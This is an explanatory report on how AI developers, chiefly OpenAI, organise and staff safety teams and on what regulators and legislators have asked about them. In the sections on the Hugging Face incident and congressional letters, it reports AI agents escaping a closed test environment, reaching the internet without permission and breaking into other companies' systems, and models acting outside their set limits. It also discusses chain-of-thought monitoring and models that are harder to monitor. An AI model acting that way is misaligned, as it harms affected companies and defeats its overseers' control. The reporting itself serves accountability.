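# Do regulators examine how technology companies staff and organise AI safety?

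## What safety teams do and what an authority can ask about them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have safety teams, whose main job is to assess or reduce the dangers of those models. The teams go by different names; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used "preparedness", "alignment" and "safety systems". Companies largely decide for themselves how big these teams are and whom they answer to, and they reorganise often. An authority that wants to know how well a developer controls its risks can read what the company publishes. It can also ask about the staff and chain of command behind those documents, which is harder.

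### The work

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* broadly shows what safety staff do. Before a release, they run evaluations, which are tests used as proxies for dangerous abilities. One concern is whether a model could help a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI sorts models into tiers of danger for these weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The company's definition of the harms it considers includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

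A low test score can help rule out a danger, but a high score does not prove that the danger is real. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world. Staff therefore add other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave. Someone then makes what the company calls a holistic judgment, which is one reason it matters who that person is.

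Safety staff also choose safeguards and advise on whether the remaining risk is low enough to launch the model. After the launch, they use automatic filters and human reviewers to monitor how people use it. When something goes wrong, they look for the cause and work out whether the law requires the company to report it.

### Where a team can sit

Some companies put safety staff inside research, next to the people who train the models. OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This arrangement lets safety staff object while a model is still in training and easy to correct. The drawback is that their manager is also responsible for getting the model finished.

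A safety team inside a product division is closer to users and sees abuse as it happens, but it reports to the executive whose launch it may need to delay.

The alternative is a separate team that answers to the chief executive or the board. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the models that companies use internally, proposes a version of this in which one team would assess a system and write a report, and a separate, more senior board, possibly of outside experts, would decide whether the company may use it. Such separation makes a team more independent but less informed, because people outside the research group depend on the researchers to tell them what is going on.

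### The three lines of defence

Risk managers have a standard vocabulary for these positions. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when banking supervisors began to recommend it. Schuett (2022) explained how it would apply to an AI company in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*.

The first line is the people whose work creates the risks, from the researchers and product managers who build and ship the models up to executives such as the chief technology officer. They are also responsible for managing those risks. The second line, typically risk managers and lawyers, oversees the first. Its members supply expertise, monitor how the builders handle risk and challenge them when they handle it badly. Both lines are part of management, while the third line, internal audit, is independent of it. Internal auditors check everyone else's work and report to the board of directors.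 Non-executive directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who does not work for those executives.

A safety team doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Designing filters for a model is first-line work because it manages the risk of the company's own product, but testing a colleague's model and arguing against its release is oversight. Schuett observed, however, that technical safety and governance teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he was inclined not to give them that role. A developer could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have nobody who independently checks whether its precautions work. When Schuett wrote, big technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected the wider social risks of AI. Medium-sized laboratories, among which he counted OpenAI and DeepMind,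 usually had no internal audit team.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses that gap by setting out the practical choices: whether auditors look at single models, whole systems or the company's governance; whether they are employees or contractors; how often they look; and how much secret information they see. The scope of an audit matters in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the documents in which developers set out which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Microsoft's framework got half marks for internal audit because it mentions an independent audit but leaves unclear whether the auditors test the controls on frontier models or only check that staff followed the procedure. It got zero for a central risk function because it doesn't mention one, though Microsoft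 may well have one.

It is uncertain how much the three lines model helps, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence is thin and concerns only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics he cites add that oversight staff are often too close to the people who make the money, lack the skill to challenge them, and see only what the builders choose to show. The model is useful for asking who checks whom, but having all three lines on an organisation chart does not show that a company is careful.

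### Five kinds of evidence

An authority that wants to test a company's arrangements can look for five kinds of evidence:

1. written policies;
2. named responsibilities;
3. resources, meaning headcount, budget and computing power;
4. reporting lines and the power to stop a launch;
5. records of decisions and of changes over time.

Policies are the easiest information for an authority to get. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on 28 May to explain how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The company states there that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but the framework does not show whether staff have enough time to assess that risk.

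OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older safety framework, sets out who is responsible for decisions about safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. An investigator who reads the framework knows whom to question after an accident and that management can overrule the advisers.

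Figures on resources are harder to find. One of the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 was "empowering trust and safety teams", which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists as one of its indicators. The promise has no number in it, so a company could claim to have kept it with a team of almost any size. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute overhead. That is more informative, though an outsider would still want to know the total and the previous year's share.

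OpenAI (2025) stated that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. This power belongs to directors, who rank above the managers who want to launch. Its usefulness depends on how concerns reach the committee. If a tester's concern has to go through the head of research, then the head of research decides, in practice, what the directors hear.

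Records show how people used their powers. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. An investigator could compare this record with later events. Old versions of a policy are also useful, because a reader needs both the old and new versions to see which duties moved and which disappeared. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

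Policies and job titles are often public, but an authority usually has to ask for launch memos, budgets and the real chain of command.

### From a letter to a consent order

A company can answer a voluntary request late, in part or not at all, but a court can enforce a compulsory one. *Process Enforcement*, published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, defines compulsory process as requests for information that a court may order the recipient to obey. If the recipient refuses, the authority usually has to go to court to get that order. The six instruments below run only roughly from weak to strong, because an instrument with little legal force can still cover a company's internal workings in detail.

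Any legislator can write a letter requesting information. Refusing to answer carries no legal penalty, though it may bring bad press or a hearing. The Supreme Court remarked in 1927 that requests alone sometimes fail and that volunteered information is not always complete or accurate. Garvey (2021), in *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities*, quoted the passage to a House subcommittee as the reason Congress needs some way to compel disclosure.

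Congress can compel answers with a subpoena, a formal order to produce documents or testify. House and Senate rules give every standing committee this power. The subject must be one on which Congress could legislate, and questions about AI safety staff would probably meet that test. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Contempt of Congress* (2023) gives the penalty as a fine of up to $100,000 and between one and twelve months in prison. Congress cannot prosecute anyone, so the Justice Department decides whether to bring a case. It sought to indict two of the ten people whom the House held in criminal contempt between 2008 and June 2023. The risk to a company is probably greater than those numbers suggest, because most of the department's refusals to prosecute officials involved executive privilege, the president's claim to keep information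 from Congress, which a private developer does not have.

A conviction does not force a company to produce the documents, so a committee can bring a civil suit to obtain them. A judge may then order the company to comply and punish further defiance as contempt of court. As Garvey explained, the Senate has a statute for such suits, while the House has relied on its own votes to authorise them, and in 2021 the courts were considering its authority to do so. Congress has seldom used either route.

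Regulators can also compel companies to provide information, and the FTC's powers explicitly cover how a company is organised. Section 6(b) of the FTC's founding act lets it order a company to answer written questions about its "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" (FTC, 2025). It does not need to suspect a violation, and it may later publish parts of what it learns. When it does suspect unfair or deceptive conduct, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, testimony and written answers. Such a demand could cover staffing if a company advertises precautions that it has nobody to carry out.

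A company that ignores a section 6(b) order gets a notice of default and has thirty days to comply before a daily penalty begins. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets the maximum at $698 a day, or about $255,000 for a full year, which is trivial for a large developer. The more serious threat is a court order to comply, because defying it can bring contempt of court. Civil investigative demands carry the same threat. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand, but The National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections* warns that such petitions seldom succeed and that, with few exceptions, they become public. A petition can therefore reveal an investigation that might otherwise have stayed confidential. Because of this confidentiality, the FTC may have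 asked about a safety team without anyone outside knowing, so the lack of a published question is weak evidence that it never asked.

When a statute requires disclosure, no authority has to send a question. A legislature decides once what every developer above some threshold must publish, and a company that stays silent breaks the law. The penalty depends on the statute. OpenAI presents its governance framework as the document that California requires. Companies still choose the wording, though, and where a law requires a description of procedures, they may be able to comply without giving any staff numbers.

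An independent auditor can examine the same material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors verify developers' safety and security claims against relevant standards, with deep access to information that the companies do not publish. A developer can hire such an auditor voluntarily, and refusing an audit has legal consequences only where a statute, a contract or an order requires one. Schuett noted that outsiders may lack context, that companies may hold back sensitive research, and that most audits capture a single moment. An audit can therefore miss later changes, such as the disbanding of a safety team.

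The strongest of the six is the consent order, a settlement that binds a company's later conduct. At the FTC it begins with a complaint. The company may settle without admitting liability, but it gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The agency then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. A company that refuses to sign faces a trial before an administrative judge and may end up under an order it had no part in writing. Once an order is final, a federal court can impose up to $53,088 for each violation and can also require the company to act. A consent order could, in principle, require a developer to keep a particular reporting line in place, whereas the other five instruments would mostly just let an authority find out what the line is.

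## Safety teams reorganised: OpenAI and other developers, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has closed or moved safety teams at least four times since May 2024. Outsiders have usually learned of these changes from the press. Some of the information comes from the company's own statements or from former employees writing under their own names, and some comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI denies the most recent reported closure. Less is publicly known about safety teams at Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic.

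### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how people could steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then, spread over four years. Later accounts often omitted that the 20% applied only to computing power already secured. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* described the promise as 20% of the company's total, which would have been a much bigger commitment because OpenAI kept buying more.

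Sutskever and Leike announced on the same Tuesday in May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI, and by Friday the company had dissolved their team, which focused on long-term AI risks. An unnamed source told CNBC that OpenAI was moving some of the team's members to other teams, according to Digi24's Romanian report *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. Transformer reported that OpenAI confirmed the closure to Bloomberg and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

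Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, that his team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say how much computing power the team received. OpenAI's four-year promise of computing power still had more than three years to run, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had broken it or was just slow to keep it. The promise became even harder to check after the team closed.

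Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He also said he had given up shares in the company so that he could criticise it. Some of the eight may have left because they had supported the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, rather than over safety. Sutskever had reportedly played a key part in that attempt, and Leike, Kokotajlo and two others on the list appear not to have signed the letter in which 95% of staff demanded Altman's return.

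This is one of the few changes that an authority is known to have raised. In July 2024 five US senators, including Schatz and Luján, asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honour its 20% pledge, according to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Five months after it closed its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team's work, announced the closure and his resignation in October 2024. He wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and that he thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. The remaining members moved to other teams.

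The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. The newsletter Platformer reported its end in February, and OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". He had left by August, according to a Financial Times report cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

The Italian news agency Adnkronos, in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, lists Mission Alignment among the safety teams that OpenAI has disbanded, but it may not have been a safety team. OpenAI said that the team helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If so, its work was closer to communications than to testing models for danger, and an outsider could infer little from its closure about how carefully OpenAI was testing its models.

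There is no public sign that any authority asked about either team.

### July 2026: safety and research under one manager

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. He worked on alignment, training methods that reward a model for following safety rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that he was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) summarised a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen told them that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded into a new role, vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

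Before the change, the safety systems teams reported to Heidecke, whose title covered only safety. Afterwards they reported to Jain and, above her, to Glaese, who was also responsible for research. If a safety researcher and a model builder disagree about whether a training run is too risky, Glaese can now decide without referring the question to anyone more senior.

How much the merger changed depends on whom Heidecke reported to. Stan noted that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years. If Heidecke already reported to a research executive, the merger joined safety and research at a lower level of management, but it did not remove an independent reporting line from safety to the company's leadership.

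OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, the day after Wired's report, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later. The company therefore cannot have merged the teams in response to the attack. There is no public sign that an authority has asked about the merger.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The next change did come after the attack. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The Preparedness team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and had designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. She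 wrote that the company described the change as streamlining before its stock market flotation. The word also appeared in other headlines, including *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". OpenAI gave ETV Bharat the same statement. Constantin put the denial at the top of her article, acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

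The two accounts hardly conflict on the facts. In both, the work continues, divided by subject among different senior people. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February. Adnkronos reported that he was staying at OpenAI to concentrate on AI that can improve itself, one of the three subjects the spokesperson listed. He seems to have gone from running the whole team to leading one part of its work, while colleagues lead the others, although OpenAI has not said so.

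The public statements do not settle whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. If disbanding a team means dismissing its members or dropping its work, OpenAI did not disband this one. But a company can also disband a team by keeping everyone employed and removing their common manager, shared budget and weekly meeting. OpenAI's statement does not rule that out, because people can all report to the same head of safety without forming a team. It is equally possible that the Preparedness staff still meet, plan and sign off work together under the old name, in which case the Financial Times was wrong.

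Organisation charts from June and August would do much to settle the question, as would the number of people assigned to this work on each date and the name of whoever now combines the results. Combining them matters because someone has to give OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group a view of the whole model before the group recommends safeguards. Constantin thought the loss of that view was the real change. Jain may well supply it, though she also runs the rest of the safety work.

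The spokesperson listed a leader for each of the three categories of danger that OpenAI tracked under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

It is uncertain whether any authority has asked OpenAI for the charts, the numbers or the name. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) pressed OpenAI that September about its agents' behaviour. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company and then sued it in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. That claim would give him good reason to ask who held the Preparedness team's duties. He may have asked and received no answer, since he also complains that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog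 posts and redacted messages.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI and the researchers agree that the firings followed an internal investigation into the researchers' handling of information, but they disagree about what it found and why it led to dismissal.

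The background is a dispute about chain of thought, the working notes that many models write as they reason through a problem. Safety researchers read these notes to catch a model misbehaving, and OpenAI's staff used them to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Staff at several companies worried that newer model designs would do more of their reasoning where researchers could not read it, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build such models. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to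 Greenblatt and that he had removed the company's secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR was getting too little access, while Glaese, by OpenAI's account, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Since July she had been responsible for both the research OpenAI wanted to protect and the safety work METR was there to examine.

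On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and suspected Greenblatt. Its security staff called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, the company called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

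OpenAI's research leaders explained the decision in a note on 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for that. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has also cited a "pattern of misconduct", but that the company gave no details.

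The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. Balesni said OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, though she had asked the company to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal the hardest of the three to explain from public information.

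All three researchers fired by OpenAI deny passing confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. A few weeks later, he said part of him wished the cause had been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

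That last possibility deserves more weight than either side's official account gives it. OpenAI may have had a real rule about which channels staff could use, and the researchers may have honestly believed that their work with METR and Greenblatt allowed what they did. The written policy, the authorisation that Balesni says he received, and the findings of the investigation could show which account is right, but OpenAI has published no findings. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* covered a similar case from April 2024. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on Superalignment, after an internal investigation into leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

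NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from outside oversight, and that the company denied this. Events so far partly support the denial. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators and promised them "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

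One term that bears directly on the dismissals bars Apollo Research, another of the four evaluators, from publishing what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Korbak has said that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, Apollo will have fewer such conversations.

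Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask about the firings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

OpenAI was losing senior people across the company at the time of the dismissals and the earlier exits. By mid-August its chief revenue officer had announced her departure after less than a year, its former chief operating officer had recently left, and the executive who ran its applications business had moved to a part-time advisory role, according to ETV Bharat. The ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, had also left. A count of safety departures at OpenAI therefore means little unless it is compared with turnover in sales or engineering, and the company does not publish figures for either.

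### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about thirty people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Its members helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into design decisions. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people doing such work in that office and across its product teams. It could have done so and still lost a group that helped others apply its policy. Microsoft kept the people who wrote that policy, whereas the Financial Times described OpenAI as keeping its specialists but losing its central team. There is no public sign that an authority asked Microsoft about the cut.

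Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, a change first reported by The Information and confirmed by Meta. Most of the members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would still support this work across the company. It is unclear whether people who now worked for a product group could still delay one of its launches, and no authority appears to have asked Meta about this.

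At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the argument is about whether a safety team should exist. In February 2026 The Verge quoted an unnamed former employee who called safety there a dead organisation. Musk answered such criticism by saying that "everyone's job is safety", and he dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to calm outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments, but in the terms of the three lines model he was describing a company with a first line and no second, because nobody has the job of checking the builders. Regulators in several places were already looking into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, but there is no public sign that they asked xAI how many people worked on safety or whom those people reported to.

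Anthropic's best-known changes in 2026 were resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, left in February and published a letter warning of a world in peril and saying he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of a particular failure. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that some people in the field thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. He told the Journal that he had been shaken by METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which concerned a competitor's agents. His resignation is therefore better evidence of his view of the industry than of how Anthropic organises its safety work. There is no record of any authority asking Anthropic about either resignation.

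## Letters and hearings: what legislators have asked

Members of the US Congress sent OpenAI at least ten letters about its conduct between July 2024 and October 2026. They asked about gagging clauses, computing power, security logs and dismissed researchers. In a few questions, they came close to asking how the company was organised internally: who judged how dangerous a model was, whether anyone had warned the executives, and when the board's safety committee heard about a break-in. OpenAI appears to have answered almost none of these in public.

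### The letters of 2024

Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Sam Altman on 22 July 2024, two months after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. They asked twelve questions, with answers due by 13 August (Office of Sen. Schatz, 2024). The first was whether OpenAI would honour its promise of computing power for safety research and, if not, what percentage it was giving instead. The senators could have learned a good deal from that percentage, because safety researchers need time on the company's machines to run many of their experiments.

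OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing resources it had secured by July 2023, but the senators asked more loosely about 20% of "its computing resources". At the beginning of August, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He gave no total and did not define a safety effort. Unlike the original promise to a single team, Altman's version could cover almost anything from content filters to security reviews. The senators had asked a good question but let the company decide what counted as safety work and what total the 20% was measured against.

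Four of the senators' other questions concerned what employees could say, and to whom. They asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce agreements that permanently barred staff from criticising it, and to drop any terms that could punish critics through their shares, for example by keeping them out of a share sale. OpenAI said it had removed the non-disparagement terms, according to Whistleblower Network News.

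The senators also asked OpenAI to describe its channels for whistleblowers "and to whom those channels report". This is the letter's only reference to a chain of command, and it concerns complaints rather than the people who test models. The senators did not ask where the members of the Superalignment team had gone or who now led their work, although their first footnote links to an article about the resignations of the team's two leaders. OpenAI could have volunteered this information in answering their last question, about how it would keep its 2023 promises to the White House, since one promise was to empower its trust and safety teams.

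Two more letters followed within three weeks. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote on 1 August after obtaining a copy of a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The whistleblowers had complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley was concerned that the agreements were keeping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. A week later Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a representative, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and guarded against conflicts of interest, including how staff were using a new safety hotline.

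All three letters were about whether employees could disclose problems outside the company. That matters to any authority, since much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's safety teams comes from former members. But a company could let every employee speak freely and still underfund its safety staff or give them no say over a launch.

In September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee took testimony from former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the senators that the team no longer existed and that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders testified voluntarily and said more about the team's resources than Altman had in his post. But this was one former employee's account, and the senators had no budget or staffing records from OpenAI to check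 it against.

### Casar's 23 questions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible. According to Casar's later summary of the published reports, some 700 agents took part, and the tests continued even though OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July.

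Congress reacted quickly, though at first without much detail. In a letter dated 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House's cybersecurity subcommittee, asked Altman for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were troubled that OpenAI seemed to have missed the attack while it was under way, but they asked no written questions and did not mention staffing.

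Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent Altman a far more thorough letter on 10 August, joined by 28 other members of the House. It contained 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and asked him to answer them and release the logs by 24 August. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published the full text. Most of the questions are technical, such as when the agents reached the internet, what data they took, what their instructions were and how often anything similar had happened in the past year. Three concern how the company organises its safety work.

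Question 11 would have revealed the most. Casar asked at what level OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, on what date and by whom, and whether the safeguards required by that classification were in place before the test began. A full answer would have given him the person or committee responsible, their decision and a date to compare with that of the attack. He did not ask whom that person reported to, which would have given him the reporting line as well.

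In question 6 he asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of the risk, how it had responded and why that had not been enough. In question 21 he asked about the company's rules for escalating an incident to its leadership and for telling affected companies, the police or governments, and whether staff had followed those rules.

Casar also asked at what point OpenAI could have halted the attack and what that would have required, but not who had the authority to halt it. In question 22 he noted that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework prescribed. The company said this was because the model could not act by itself over long periods, although it admitted that it had no robust test for that ability. Casar asked what the company was now doing to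 comply with its framework, but did not ask who had made the decision or whether any safety staff had objected.

He asked 23 questions, none of them about how many people worked on safety or whom they answered to, although the press had reported the merger of safety and research only a month earlier.

His choice is easy to defend. After a break-in, a legislator first needs to know what happened, who suffered from it and whether it could happen again, and an organisation chart shows none of that. But OpenAI's own account of the attack suggests that the company's organisation played a part. Stanciuc (2026) drew on that account for a timeline in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and going onto the internet without permission. OpenAI says the implications were not understood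 at the time. Its security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Some people at OpenAI had seen the behaviour for nearly two months, and the tests resumed anyway. The next question is whom the internal team told. If its members told nobody because they thought the behaviour was a harmless bug, a different reporting line would have changed nothing. If they told a manager who had a model to finish, the reporting line would partly explain the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened from the timeline alone.

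OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, a week late. It referred him to a conference talk, a blog post, the outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports by Hugging Face and another company, JFrog. Casar wrote back on 2 September that the response was insufficient and that OpenAI had not released the logs. He listed nine unresolved matters, including who had classified the models, and gave the company until 15 September. When he wrote again at the end of October, he still referred to the August reply, so he had probably received nothing fuller.

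Casar had also written to Anthropic on 10 August, about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge. The letter had 21 other signatories, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's reply did not satisfy him either. In the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained that the company had failed to answer most of the questions fully. It bothered him most that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside the limits set for it.

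### Two senators write on the same day

On 9 September two senators from opposite parties wrote separately to Altman. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, had learned of the breaches. He also asked what role the committee had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with outside auditors. He wanted to know whether the company or its board had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations, and asked to see any such recommendations.

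These questions would test whether the committee has real power. If its members learned of the attack from the newspapers, they could hardly have used their authority to stop anything. It would be worse if they had made recommendations and management had ignored them, which a list of rejected recommendations would show. An empty list would be harder to interpret, because a committee that never disagrees with management may be either satisfied or passive.

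Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had launched its Astra model after acknowledging that people would find it harder to monitor. He did not ask who had approved the launch or advised against it. His deadline was 24 September, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened a formal investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. He said it was "reckless" of OpenAI to keep testing after it knew its agents were misbehaving.

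MeriTalk (2026), a trade publication on government technology, has the fullest summary of Hawley's six-page letter. Hawley asked for a timeline with exact times, the identity of every model involved, and an explanation of how the agents reached the internet. He also asked why the outside auditors had such limited access. His question about OpenAI's decisions to continue testing after the early signs bears most on the chain of command, because it would be difficult to explain those decisions without saying who made them.

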